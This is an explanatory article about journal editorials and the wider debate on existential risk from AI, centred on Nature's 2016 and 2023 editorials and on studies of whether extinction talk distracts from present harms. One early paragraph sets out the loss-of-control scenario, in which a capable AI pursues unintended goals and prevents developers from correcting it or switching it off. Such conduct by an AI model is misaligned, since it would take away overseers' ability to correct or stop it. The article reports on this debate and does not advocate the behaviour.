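# Editorials in Nature, Science and other scientific journals on AI existential risk

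## The 2023 extinction warnings and the ways a journal can respond

In 2023 several of the scientists who had built modern artificial intelligence (AI) and the heads of leading AI companies warned that the technology might cause human extinction. *Nature* and *Science*, the two best-known general science journals, publish editorials, commentary and journalism as well as research papers, as do medical journals such as *The Lancet* and *The BMJ*. *Nature* responded to the warning in an editorial in June 2023. Other journals also discussed it, some in their own name and some through outside authors.

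An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone survived. Most of the argument concerns systems more capable than those of 2023, often called frontier AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a group that changes every few months. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, but people use the term loosely. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, described how its meaning has slipped since it spread beyond technical papers. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of the AI company OpenAI both said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed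 out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The warnings describe two routes to catastrophe, loss of control and misuse. In the first, developers train a system without understanding how it reaches its decisions, and it ends up pursuing something they did not intend. They can correct it or switch it off while it is weak, but once it plans, writes software and persuades people better than they do, it may be able to prevent that. Humanity's future would then depend on goals that nobody chose. In the second, a person, group or state deliberately uses AI to do harm that was previously impossible for them, for instance by designing a pathogen or disabling the computer systems a society relies on. Critics dispute every step, especially whether AI will become that much more capable than people, and whether developers would fail to notice and fix a fault in its goals before it did.

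### From the pause letter to Bletchley Park

The year's public warnings began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit, dated the letter 22 March, but according to DAIR (2023), a research institute critical of it, the letter was published on 28 March. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The signatories asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization", alongside questions about propaganda and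 the automation of jobs. The Decoder named Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signers. The institute later counted 31,810 signatures.

Geoffrey Hinton had not signed. He was 75, worked at Google, and had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for helping develop the neural networks behind current AI. At the start of May he announced that he had left the company and could now speak freely. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted scientists to make sure they could control AI before they expanded it further, and he feared its power to produce convincing hoaxes. Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported that he regretted his life's work and doubted that anyone could keep "bad actors" from misusing it.

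The interview carried weight because Hinton had changed his mind about timing. He had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away" but no longer did, as quoted in The Millennial Source's *Why did Geoffrey Hinton, aka the “Godfather of AI,” leave Google?* (2023). He simply compared the AI of five years earlier with the AI of 2023 and projected the same difference forward. This is a weak basis for a forecast, but Hinton had strong professional reasons to think well of the technology. He also said that Google had behaved responsibly.

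Four weeks later, his name was first on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May and called the extinction statement below. Its full text is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its signers, unlike those of the March letter, asked for no particular measure. The Center, a non-profit group in San Francisco, explained in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make widely known how many experts shared that concern. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement posted the same day on the internet forum LessWrong, described this hope in terms of the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice in public and still be taken seriously. Journal editors have some influence over that range, which is one reason their reaction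 mattered.

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was released, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. Among them were the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders did not sign, and called it crucial to deal with the damage AI was already doing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks. He argued that the world should build safeguards before it needed them, noting that few people had worried about pandemics before COVID-19.

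The United Kingdom hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed a text that the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They traced the dangers of frontier AI to intentional misuse and to "unintended issues of control", and said they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They accepted a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not mention extinction. They also listed bias, privacy, fairness and deceptive content, and called all of these critically important. The declaration thus covered both sets of concerns, though only in general terms.

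### The case for attending to present harms

In spring 2023, researchers who had spent years documenting the harms AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and surveillance, objected to the warnings at once. Some found their own work cited in support of the warnings. The March letter claimed that "extensive research" had shown profound risks, and the first item in the accompanying footnote was a 2021 paper, usually known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots).

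That paper's authors, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, argued that the harms are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do with automated systems. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Mitchell added, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

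Mittelstadt and Wachter, two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, gave a similar answer to Hinton's interview in *No need to wait for the future*. They gave the example of a recruitment program that favours men for a computing job because it has learned from data in which most computer experts are men. They cited the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, which banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked human and were usually wrong, and they complained that companies did not publish the data needed to measure AI's environmental impact. They then argued against Hinton, claiming that AI was not on a path towards machines that could surpass human intelligence and that dwelling on imagined catastrophes diverts attention from real dangers. The second claim is known here as the distraction hypothesis.

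Later test results count against the forecast about AI's path. In the tests that the AGI Society collected in September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments in which a system must work out the goals without instructions. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Mittelstadt and Wachter's examples of present harm do not depend on that forecast. Neither does the distraction hypothesis, but it is a claim about human attention that needs its own evidence, and they offered none.

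A more careful objection, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared on the same day as the extinction statement. In it, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan granted that AI might one day wipe out humanity, and that recent progress had perhaps made this more likely. But they denied that preventing it was a global priority, because a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they argued, the company heads who signed should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger is further off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, then inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and corporations should come first, since people can act on those now.

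Hendrycks's point about pandemics is one reply to the second half of the dilemma, because a danger that is distant or of unknown date can still need early work if the defences take long to build. The first half assumes that a company can remove the danger by stopping its work. Hinton had already mentioned a reason to doubt this, that somebody else would have done the work anyway, though he called it "the normal excuse". Much therefore depends on how soon dangerous systems might arrive and how long preparation takes. Hinton had just revised his estimate of when they might arrive. Lazar and colleagues gave no estimate, and wrote only that they thought most signatories believed runaway AI to be "a way off yet".

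They had two other arguments that do not depend on dates. They wrote that any harm a rogue AI could do would be far more likely to come earlier from a "rogue human" with AI's help. If that is right, misuse deserves more concern relative to loss of control, but the size of the combined risk is still unknown. They also suspected that rules against future rogue systems would entrench the companies whose leaders were asking for those rules. That suspicion is about who should write the rules, so a person can share it and still think the risk is real.

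### Whose view an article carries

Editors can respond to a dispute like this by stating their own position or publishing someone else's. Readers can easily miss the difference because both kinds of article appear under the journal's name, often only a few pages apart.

An unsigned editorial gives the journal's own view. Philip Campbell, then editor-in-chief of *Nature*, told Grant around 2010, in *Editorials*, that the journal had run such pieces throughout its 140-year history and that they represent "the voice of the publication". *The art of medicine*, an account of how *The Lancet* produces its weekly issue, describes that journal's editorials in nearly the same words. The person who drafts an unsigned editorial does not control the final text. Grant reported that *The Lancet* had dismissed a senior editor after she complained that colleagues had substantially changed one she had written.

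Caleb Alexander, a physician who had written about unsigned editorials, warned that readers tend to give them undue authority and that naming the writer might moderate this. An experiment on a different subject suggests that an editorial can also reduce trust in scientists who had no part in it. Researchers showed 2,000 American voters *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in the 2020 presidential election and compared them with 2,000 who had not seen it. Semafor reported that the endorsement hardly changed anyone's opinion of the candidates, but it lowered Donald Trump's supporters' trust in *Nature* and in scientists generally.

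A guest editorial appears on the same page, but outside authors sign it and speak for themselves. *Science* treats every article this way. Its masthead carried a notice, which Grant quoted, that all its articles, including editorials, are signed and "reflect the individual views of the authors". They do not give the official position of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. So even a staff member's editorial is formally one person's opinion. *The BMJ* began signing its editorials in the mid-1980s. *PLoS Medicine* combined a collective byline, "The PLoS Medicine Editors", with a list further down of who had contributed what.

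Outside authors also write longer policy and analysis articles, which *Nature* calls Comment and *Science* calls Policy Forum. These often have references and academic authors, and look much like research papers. They may or may not have passed peer review, the check by independent experts that research papers undergo. *Science* left peer review of commentary to "the Editors' discretion", according to its guidance as quoted in the forum thread *Are comments considered publications*. Publication of such an article shows only that the editors thought it worth reading.

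News features are journalism. According to the website of the ScienceWriters meeting, *Nature*'s features run from 1,600 to 3,200 words and explore a topic in more depth than a news story allows. The reporter collects other people's views, and a striking sentence in a feature may come from a source whom the next source contradicts. An archived guide for contributors, *Nature*'s *Other submitted material*, grouped news, features and editorials under one heading as sections that the journal's editors write or commission. This grouping may not have helped readers tell them apart. Readers' letters went into a separate section, Correspondence.

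A case from 2026 shows this confusion. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Nature* that current language models already amount to AGI. They reasoned that general intelligence requires breadth across many fields and real competence within them, but not perfection, which no human has. Johnson, writing for the University of California, San Diego, made clear that the article was a Comment *Nature* had invited from four academics there. A post on the technology site Conffab, also titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), reproduced the article's opening without the authors' names. The writer then marvelled that *Nature*, with its history of more than 150 years, "is essentially saying" that these systems have human-level intelligence. Checking PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, would not have corrected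 the mistake, because its record names all four authors but classifies the piece as "News".

*Nature* had taken no such position. It also published a short reply in which the researchers Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Gary Marcus rejected the claim. They argued that high test scores do not amount to flexible intelligence in the real world, and set out their case at greater length in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. Marcus had signed the March 2023 letter asking for a pause.

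## Nature's editorials of 2016 and 2023

*Nature* gave its own view of the danger in 2016, seven years before the extinction statement, prompted by a mock prize. That January, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award, for the year's worst ideas against technology, to the scientists and celebrities who had warned in 2015 that AI could doom humanity. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, singled out Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. ITIF (2016) reported that the "alarmists" came first of ten nominees, with 27% of the public vote. Campaigners for a ban on "killer robots" were also nominated.

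Atkinson did not think that Musk or Hawking was really a Luddite, and he noted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. But he argued that science-fiction scenarios like theirs spook politicians and the public, which erodes support for research. ITIF added that panic could discourage investment and that alarm about AI distracts attention from its benefits. In 2023 *Nature* also complained that such alarm was a distraction, but from AI's harms, and claimed that it encourages investment.

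Nature replied to ITIF on 26 April 2016 with an unsigned editorial, "Anticipating artificial intelligence". Symons, in *Artificial concerns?*, a report for the bioethics news site BioEdge, described it as a defence of the "legitimate concerns" of Musk and Hawking. In the passage reprinted in Ethical Psychology's *Anticipating artificial intelligence* (2016), the editors wrote that machines which outperform people "across the board" could improve themselves beyond human control, and that the interests of such machines might not match ours. They called this an extreme scenario but added that it "cannot be discounted". The editors thus accepted, on the journal's behalf, that people could lose control of AI, though they claimed little more than that the probability of this was not zero.

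The editors' main answer to ITIF was that it was misleading to treat every worry about AI as a worry about runaway machines. Someone who finds runaway machines absurd can still fear mass surveillance, which few people foresaw when the internet spread and which AI could make more powerful. The editors also listed attacks on cities and industries that depend too heavily on AI, and drones that make lethal decisions alone. In a passage Symons quoted, they called permanent mass unemployment "perhaps all too real". They considered the risks of surveillance and weapons "more immediate", but did not dismiss the extreme scenario for that reason.

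Symons took the editorial to be an attack on the "fanciful futurism" of the think tank ITIF. The editors later summarised it differently in an editorial about automation and jobs (Nature, 2017). They recalled noting that even academics had split into sceptics and "fanciful futurists", and introduced a special issue meant to explore some middle ground. The phrase therefore probably referred to one side of an academic dispute and had little to do with ITIF.

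Six months after the 2016 editorial, *Nature* printed a Comment with a different emphasis, *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016). Its two outside authors had just helped to organise four White House workshops on AI. According to the article's summary, fears about AI's future impact were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". The distraction hypothesis had therefore appeared in *Nature* by 2016, though under the names of outside authors. Crawford and Calo wrote that hospitals and courts already used autonomous systems, but researchers had no agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on people. They wanted studies of AI in its social setting, for instance of whether software that predicts crime from historical data leads to overpolicing of marginalised communities.

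### The editorial of June 2023

The editors adopted it themselves about four weeks after the extinction statement, in Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The passages discussed below come from works that quote the editorial, most of which criticize it. The main exception is the website of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, which reproduced two paragraphs. The editors had quoted the institute's director.

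The editors reported that many AI researchers and ethicists were frustrated by the "doomsday talk" that dominated debates about AI, and sided with them. They argued that such talk distracts from present harms, serves technology firms, and lets too narrow a group run the debate. All three claims are about the discussion rather than how likely AI is to cause human extinction, though each might bear on that indirectly.

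The headline states the argument from distraction. The editors also compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues, as quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments that count against this claim. Even if talk of extinction did distract people from other problems, the danger of extinction would be just as large.

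To conclude that people should stop talking, one needs a further premise, for example that the danger is very small or that nobody can usefully do anything about it yet. Without one, the headline's reasoning would apply equally to any long-term problem, since some damage is always being done today. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who works mainly on AI safety, wrote that there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if existential risk from AI is a ghost story, but that efforts to silence the discussion are misguided if the risk is real.

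The argument still has some force even if the risk is real. Hearings, budgets and front pages have limited room, and people who warn of extinction can avoid using all of it. They can also favour measures that help with both kinds of harm, such as outside audits of AI systems.

### Who profits from talk of doom

The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it, so that they can benefit from it and control it. They said this benefits technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Price left out the part about nations when he quoted the passage, and he thought the editors were questioning the motives of the scientists who had given the warnings. The full argument is less personal, since firms could gain in this way even if everyone who warned of extinction was sincere. The remark about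 the magician is harder to defend, because a magician misdirects people on purpose.

In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, had been blunter about motives, calling the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". If someone believes in the risk because the heads of AI companies have affirmed it, those executives' motives matter. They could all gain if investors thought their products immensely powerful, so their signatures are weaker evidence than those of people with nothing to sell. But this should not lower a reasonable estimate of the risk by much, because in 2023 the case for it did not rest mainly on their word. Hinton had left Google, and Bengio and Russell were university professors. The argument about loss of control is also public, so readers can judge it without trusting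 anyone who makes it.

It is unclear whether talk of extinction attracts money. ITIF asserted in 2016 that it scares investors off, and it could attract some investors while deterring others. The claim that such talk shields the industry from regulation looks weaker. The signatories of the March letter had been ready to accept a government moratorium, and the British government was preparing its summit. Häggström described "accelerationists", among them the investor Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun of Meta, who fear that excessive concern about safety will bring too much regulation. They would have less reason to oppose talk of extinction if it reliably protected the industry from rules.

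The editors also put the claim more narrowly, writing that such talk hinders effective regulation of the harms AI is causing now. This version is easier to defend, because a parliament could pass strict rules for hypothetical future systems and still leave biased recruitment software unregulated. It also fits the suspicion of Lazar and his co-authors that such rules would entrench the leading companies. On that view, companies welcome some rules and avoid others, which is more plausible than that they escape regulation altogether.

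If the extinction risk is real, the step in the argument about competing nations matters more. Competitors in a race have less time to test their systems, so anyone who fears loss of control has a reason to avoid language that makes governments want to win. Häggström, who takes the risk seriously, observed that the heads of the three leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement and were racing ahead anyway. *Nature*'s editors pointed out that countries were already competing to build AI-powered military technology, and that this was increasing the risk of catastrophic conflict, "doomsday, perhaps", though not the kind that dominated the extinction debate. Price and the economist Tyler Cowen, who both criticised the editorial for its treatment of existential risk, did not mention this passage.

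### Who takes part in the debate

The editors also complained that a "homogeneous group of company executives and technologists" dominated the conversation about AI's risks and regulation, while other communities had no part in it. They quoted Amba Kak, AI Now's director, who said that letters by industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". They wrote that consultations such as the upcoming UK summit must invite researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of communities that the technology has harmed or is likely to harm.

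A homogeneous group can be right, and its narrowness would count against the risk only if outsiders knew something that should lower the estimate. Critics of the loss-of-control argument doubt that developers would fail to notice and fix a fault in an AI's goals, and people who study AI in hospitals, courts and recruitment may have evidence for this because they know a lot about how organisations deal with faults. But their evidence could just as easily raise the estimate, for instance if they found that organisations ignore known faults for years. Including a wider range of experts should improve the estimate, but nobody can tell in advance whether it would rise or fall.

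The case for including affected communities rests on the principle that people who bear a risk should have some say in decisions about it, whatever their expertise. If AI could kill everyone, everyone bears the risk, and a few executives have even less right to settle the matter among themselves. So the argument from inclusion is stronger if existential risk is real, although the editors used it to criticize people who talk about that risk. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, later combined it with the argument from company interests. They thought an ethical critique of AI should start from the concentration of power in a few technology giants, and that the remedy was to work with the people left behind.

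The summit's organisers did not satisfy the demand. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reports that on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in an open letter that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI". According to Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, they called the involvement of civil society "selective and limited", which implies that the organisers had let some groups in. The signatories included AI Now and the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, which quoted a sentence from the letter that combines all three of the editorial's arguments. It describes a closed-door event, too concerned with remote "existential risks" from systems that "the very same corporations" had built.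 The Bletchley Declaration did include the subjects that the signatories cared about, although by their account most of the people they wanted included were not at the summit.

### Practical proposals and a closing contrast

Critics of *Nature*'s editorial mostly passed over the rest of it, which was more practical. The editors asked governments to set up legal frameworks for AI and to apply existing laws. Their model was the code of ethics that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had adopted in April 2023. Under the code, researchers who study human participants should first get approval from an ethics board. The editors wanted all institutions to follow this approach and to ensure their boards had the expertise to examine potentially risky AI research.

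The editors ended with the sentences that critics quote most. They wrote that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and contrasted these with serious discussion about "actual risks" and action to contain them. It is hard to believe that they objected only to fearmongering and would have welcomed a sober discussion of extinction, because they told people in the headline to stop talking, and the word "actual" suggests that existential risks are not real. To support that suggestion, they needed an argument that AI is unlikely to escape human control or to give someone the means to kill billions. Their arguments about distraction, company interests and inclusion do not show this, for the reasons given above.

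### First reactions

Cowen responded the next day in *Nature on AGI risk*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He did not share the fear of extinction, and Häggström counts him among the accelerationists, but he complained that the editors had dismissed the risk "pretty summarily, without engagement", and called their rhetoric second-rate and conformist. He quoted the sentence about whom to invite to the summit as an example of "standard lameness" but gave no reason for rejecting it.

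Cowen also read the editorial as a sign of where mainstream scientists stood. He told people worried about extinction that they had "utterly and completely lost the mainstream debate" among scientists, policymakers and diplomats, whether they saw it or not. He thought many scientists kept them "on board" for clicks and because they liked negativity, and would desert them when it mattered. He urged them to publish formal models in peer-reviewed journals, because long blog posts, podcasts and Twitter threads would never persuade a critical mass of scientists.

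The advice was sensible whether or not they were winning. But the editorial was weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because a handful of editors write such pieces without first polling scientists. Hinton and Bengio, both prominent figures, had signed the extinction statement a month earlier. Cowen's claim about diplomacy soon looked doubtful too. That November, the governments at Bletchley accepted that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm.

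The editorial also set off an online discussion on the forum that had carried the announcement of the extinction statement. Most of the commenters were angry. One took the headline as an order from an official authority to stop discussing the most important subject in the world. Another found no arguments in the editorial, only a signal that respectable scientists should keep their distance. That criticism goes too far, because the editors did make arguments, though about the debate rather than the danger. A participant who doubted the predictions of doom admitted that his own side often relied on authority when it should have explained why the risk was not real.

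Some commenters found valid points in the editorial. The person who started the discussion thought the headline needlessly divisive and worried that regulation would become much harder if one American party came to see AI risk as the other's cause. But the same person thought the strongest passages were those on competition between nations, legal frameworks and ethics boards. The passage on ethics boards prompted the question of whether people who fear extinction should help the boards recognise dangerous AI research. The boards would first have to change a good deal, since they were not used to restricting AI research on such grounds.

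Another commenter suggested that the editors might have a point about the general public, who can contribute more to decisions about existing AI than to technical work on controlling future systems. If so, it makes sense to steer public discussion towards AI already in use. Someone replied that *Nature* also seemed to be telling researchers and policymakers what to focus on, and the editorial did contain instructions for both.

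Academic criticism followed within a month. In *Nature and the Machines*, a draft dated 22 July, Price and Connelly (2023) urged the journal to reconsider, arguing that wrongly dismissing a danger of this size would be a far worse mistake than wrongly heeding it. The editorial has since become a standard example in the academic literature. Häggström cited it as an instance of the distraction complaint, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, lists it among its references.

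### From "cannot be discounted" to "fearmongering"

The two editorials are more alike than their headlines suggest. In both, the editors wanted more attention for harms that were close or already here, and they worried about military AI. But in 2016 they were answering ITIF, which had used the doomsday scenario to make concern about AI look silly, so they protected the more ordinary concerns by separating them from that scenario. In 2023 they thought the doomsday scenario was crowding out the other concerns, and they tried to remove it from the discussion.

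The editors also changed how they described the extreme scenario, from one that "cannot be discounted" in 2016 to one they contrasted with "actual risks" in 2023. Events in between gave little reason to think it less likely, and AI had advanced quickly enough for Hinton to revise his forecast. Perhaps the editors thought the scenario as likely as before and had only become more worried about how doomsday talk affects public debate. That would explain most of what they wrote in 2023, but not the word "actual", which implies that the extreme scenario is not a real risk.

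*Nature* has given no known reason for the change, and neither Price nor Cowen nor Häggström compared the two editorials. The heads of leading AI companies had joined the warnings by 2023, which may have given the editors a new reason for suspicion. The editors may also have been influenced by experts on harms that the 2016 editorial had described as possibilities. Some of those harms had since become a field of research, and some of its experts told *Nature* that they resented the attention extinction was getting. The two editorials may also have been written by different people with different opinions.

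## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The distraction hypothesis, which *Nature*'s editors put into a headline in June 2023, is that hearing about extinction makes people give less attention to present harms such as biased software or surveillance. Showing that these harms get little attention would not prove it, because they might have got just as little if nobody had mentioned extinction.

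Talk of extinction could also distract from present harms in several ways. The public might worry less about them, newspapers might print fewer stories about them, foundations might move research money elsewhere, or regulators might spend their time on rules for systems that do not exist yet. These effects need not occur together, since a foundation can redirect its grants without any change in public opinion. Critics often don't specify which effect they mean, which makes the hypothesis hard to support or refute.

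### The argument written out

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five co-authors, most of them philosophers, tried to state the hypothesis precisely. They thought critics had made their case mainly in the media and in blog posts, without the rigour of academic debate. Their sources for the hypothesis were *Nature*'s editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and a news report in which Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch urged people to concentrate on known problems. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter of March 2023, so at least one co-author has a stake in the answer.

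Their reconstruction has two premises. According to the first, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies frame the public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues dispute both.

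For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would take anything away from present harms. Investment did rise, and they cite $25.2 billion for generative AI, nearly eight times the 2022 level. But they found no evidence that the warnings caused the rise. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the resulting rush prompted the warnings. More investment could also pay for work on both kinds of risk.

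Executives are prominent in the debate, but so they have been in policy debates about many industries. Tobacco and energy companies used their position to play down risks. The authors agree that a company lobbying for self-regulation can draw effort away from present harms, which they attribute to the ordinary pursuit of profit.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" in February 2024, and Google took the feature offline. Whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. If talk of danger helped the business, OpenAI would have had little reason to do this. Politicians also addressed present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from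 the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

These examples are rather weak evidence. Pichai was responding to a scandal about his own product and would have had to do so whatever he thought about extinction. We cannot infer from the decisions of one governor and one president what legislators would have done if nobody had given the warnings. The paper shows that critics have asserted several causal links without evidence, but the hypothesis, though unproven, could still be true.

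Their more important objection is to the other premise, which assumes that attention is fixed, so more attention to one danger means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues think that worry about extinction may raise interest in AI's harms generally, because there are many routes to a catastrophe and people who consider them end up looking at many other problems. They cite an earlier review of the evidence, which found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and that organisations working on those harms were still receiving grants.

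They concede that there could be some distraction in practice. A person worried about today's systems may want developers to remove biased and toxic material from the training data, while someone worried about loss of control may expect this to achieve nothing. A laboratory with one budget has to choose between these priorities.

### The best case for the hypothesis

In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors made a simpler argument that doesn't depend on the four effects. They argued that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. If enough well-known scientists talk about extinction, others will start talking about it too, even if everyone is sincere and no company gains. This mechanism is plausible, but the attention could come from present harms, the benefits of AI, or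 a subject unrelated to AI.

The most developed version of this argument is about governments. Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed 167 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build chatbots and other products. They sorted the risks and harms in these papers into 14 categories, including discrimination, misinformation and unreliable performance. They criticized two of the most prominent international initiatives, the UK summit at Bletchley Park and the Hiroshima process of the G7 group of rich democracies, for giving priority to speculative catastrophes and treating safety as a technical matter. They called the result a "visibility gap" between documented harms and the risks that governments discussed. Like *Nature*'s editors, they also complained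 that affected communities have little part in such decisions, so there may be nobody involved who can point out the missing harms.

This is the best case for the hypothesis because a two-day summit has a fixed number of hours, whereas a member of the public can worry about two things at once. However, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues measured only what researchers had written about. They did not count how much time officials gave to each subject, or compare these meetings with others from before the warnings.

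Another explanation for the summit's emphasis, according to Swoboda and colleagues, is that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers. Climate summits, for instance, prioritise global warming over habitat loss and air pollution. This is a good defence of giving less attention to biased recruitment software, which a country can regulate by itself. It is less convincing for the exploited labour and natural resources that go into large models, because those supply chains cross borders.

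The bioethicist Nancy Jecker has a similar complaint about newspapers. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, she suggested that outlets looking for clicks are tempted to cover distant disasters, and that technology leaders know such fears can draw attention away from the harm AI is doing now. She said most people in the industry do not need to worry that a biased algorithm will refuse them a loan or parole. She and her co-authors thought AI's medical benefits, such as helping radiologists identify high-risk patients, also lost attention.

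An essay in Scientific American accused AI companies of using "pseudoscientific research reports" to misdirect regulators towards imaginary scenarios. It described the voluntary commitments that companies made to President Biden in summer 2023 as toothless. If so, the commitments probably took up little of the regulators' time, though they may have reduced the pressure for binding rules.

Other critics rank the dangers by the evidence for each. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that after sixty years nobody has observed AI that repeatedly improves itself or deliberately works against its makers, while job losses and concentrated corporate power are already here. It concludes that people should assign a low probability to an AI catastrophe in the near future and govern the demonstrable risks first. This kind of argument could justify moving attention, because it is about the size of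 the danger. But the absence of these behaviors is informative only if they would probably have appeared by 2025, when the record stops, and for nearly all of those sixty years no computer was capable of either.

### Three experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the version of the hypothesis about the public. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody could take part more than once.

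Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with a short opening text. The second read five about present harms, the third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that any difference between the groups would come from the content, not the writing.

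Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In February they rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later realised that this question may mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be, so in May they asked separately about likelihood (the chance of the outcome within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened). In June they asked about all three.

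The table gives the main results, as the change in the average rating among people who had read the existential headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
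| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so the adjusted values are the ones to use.

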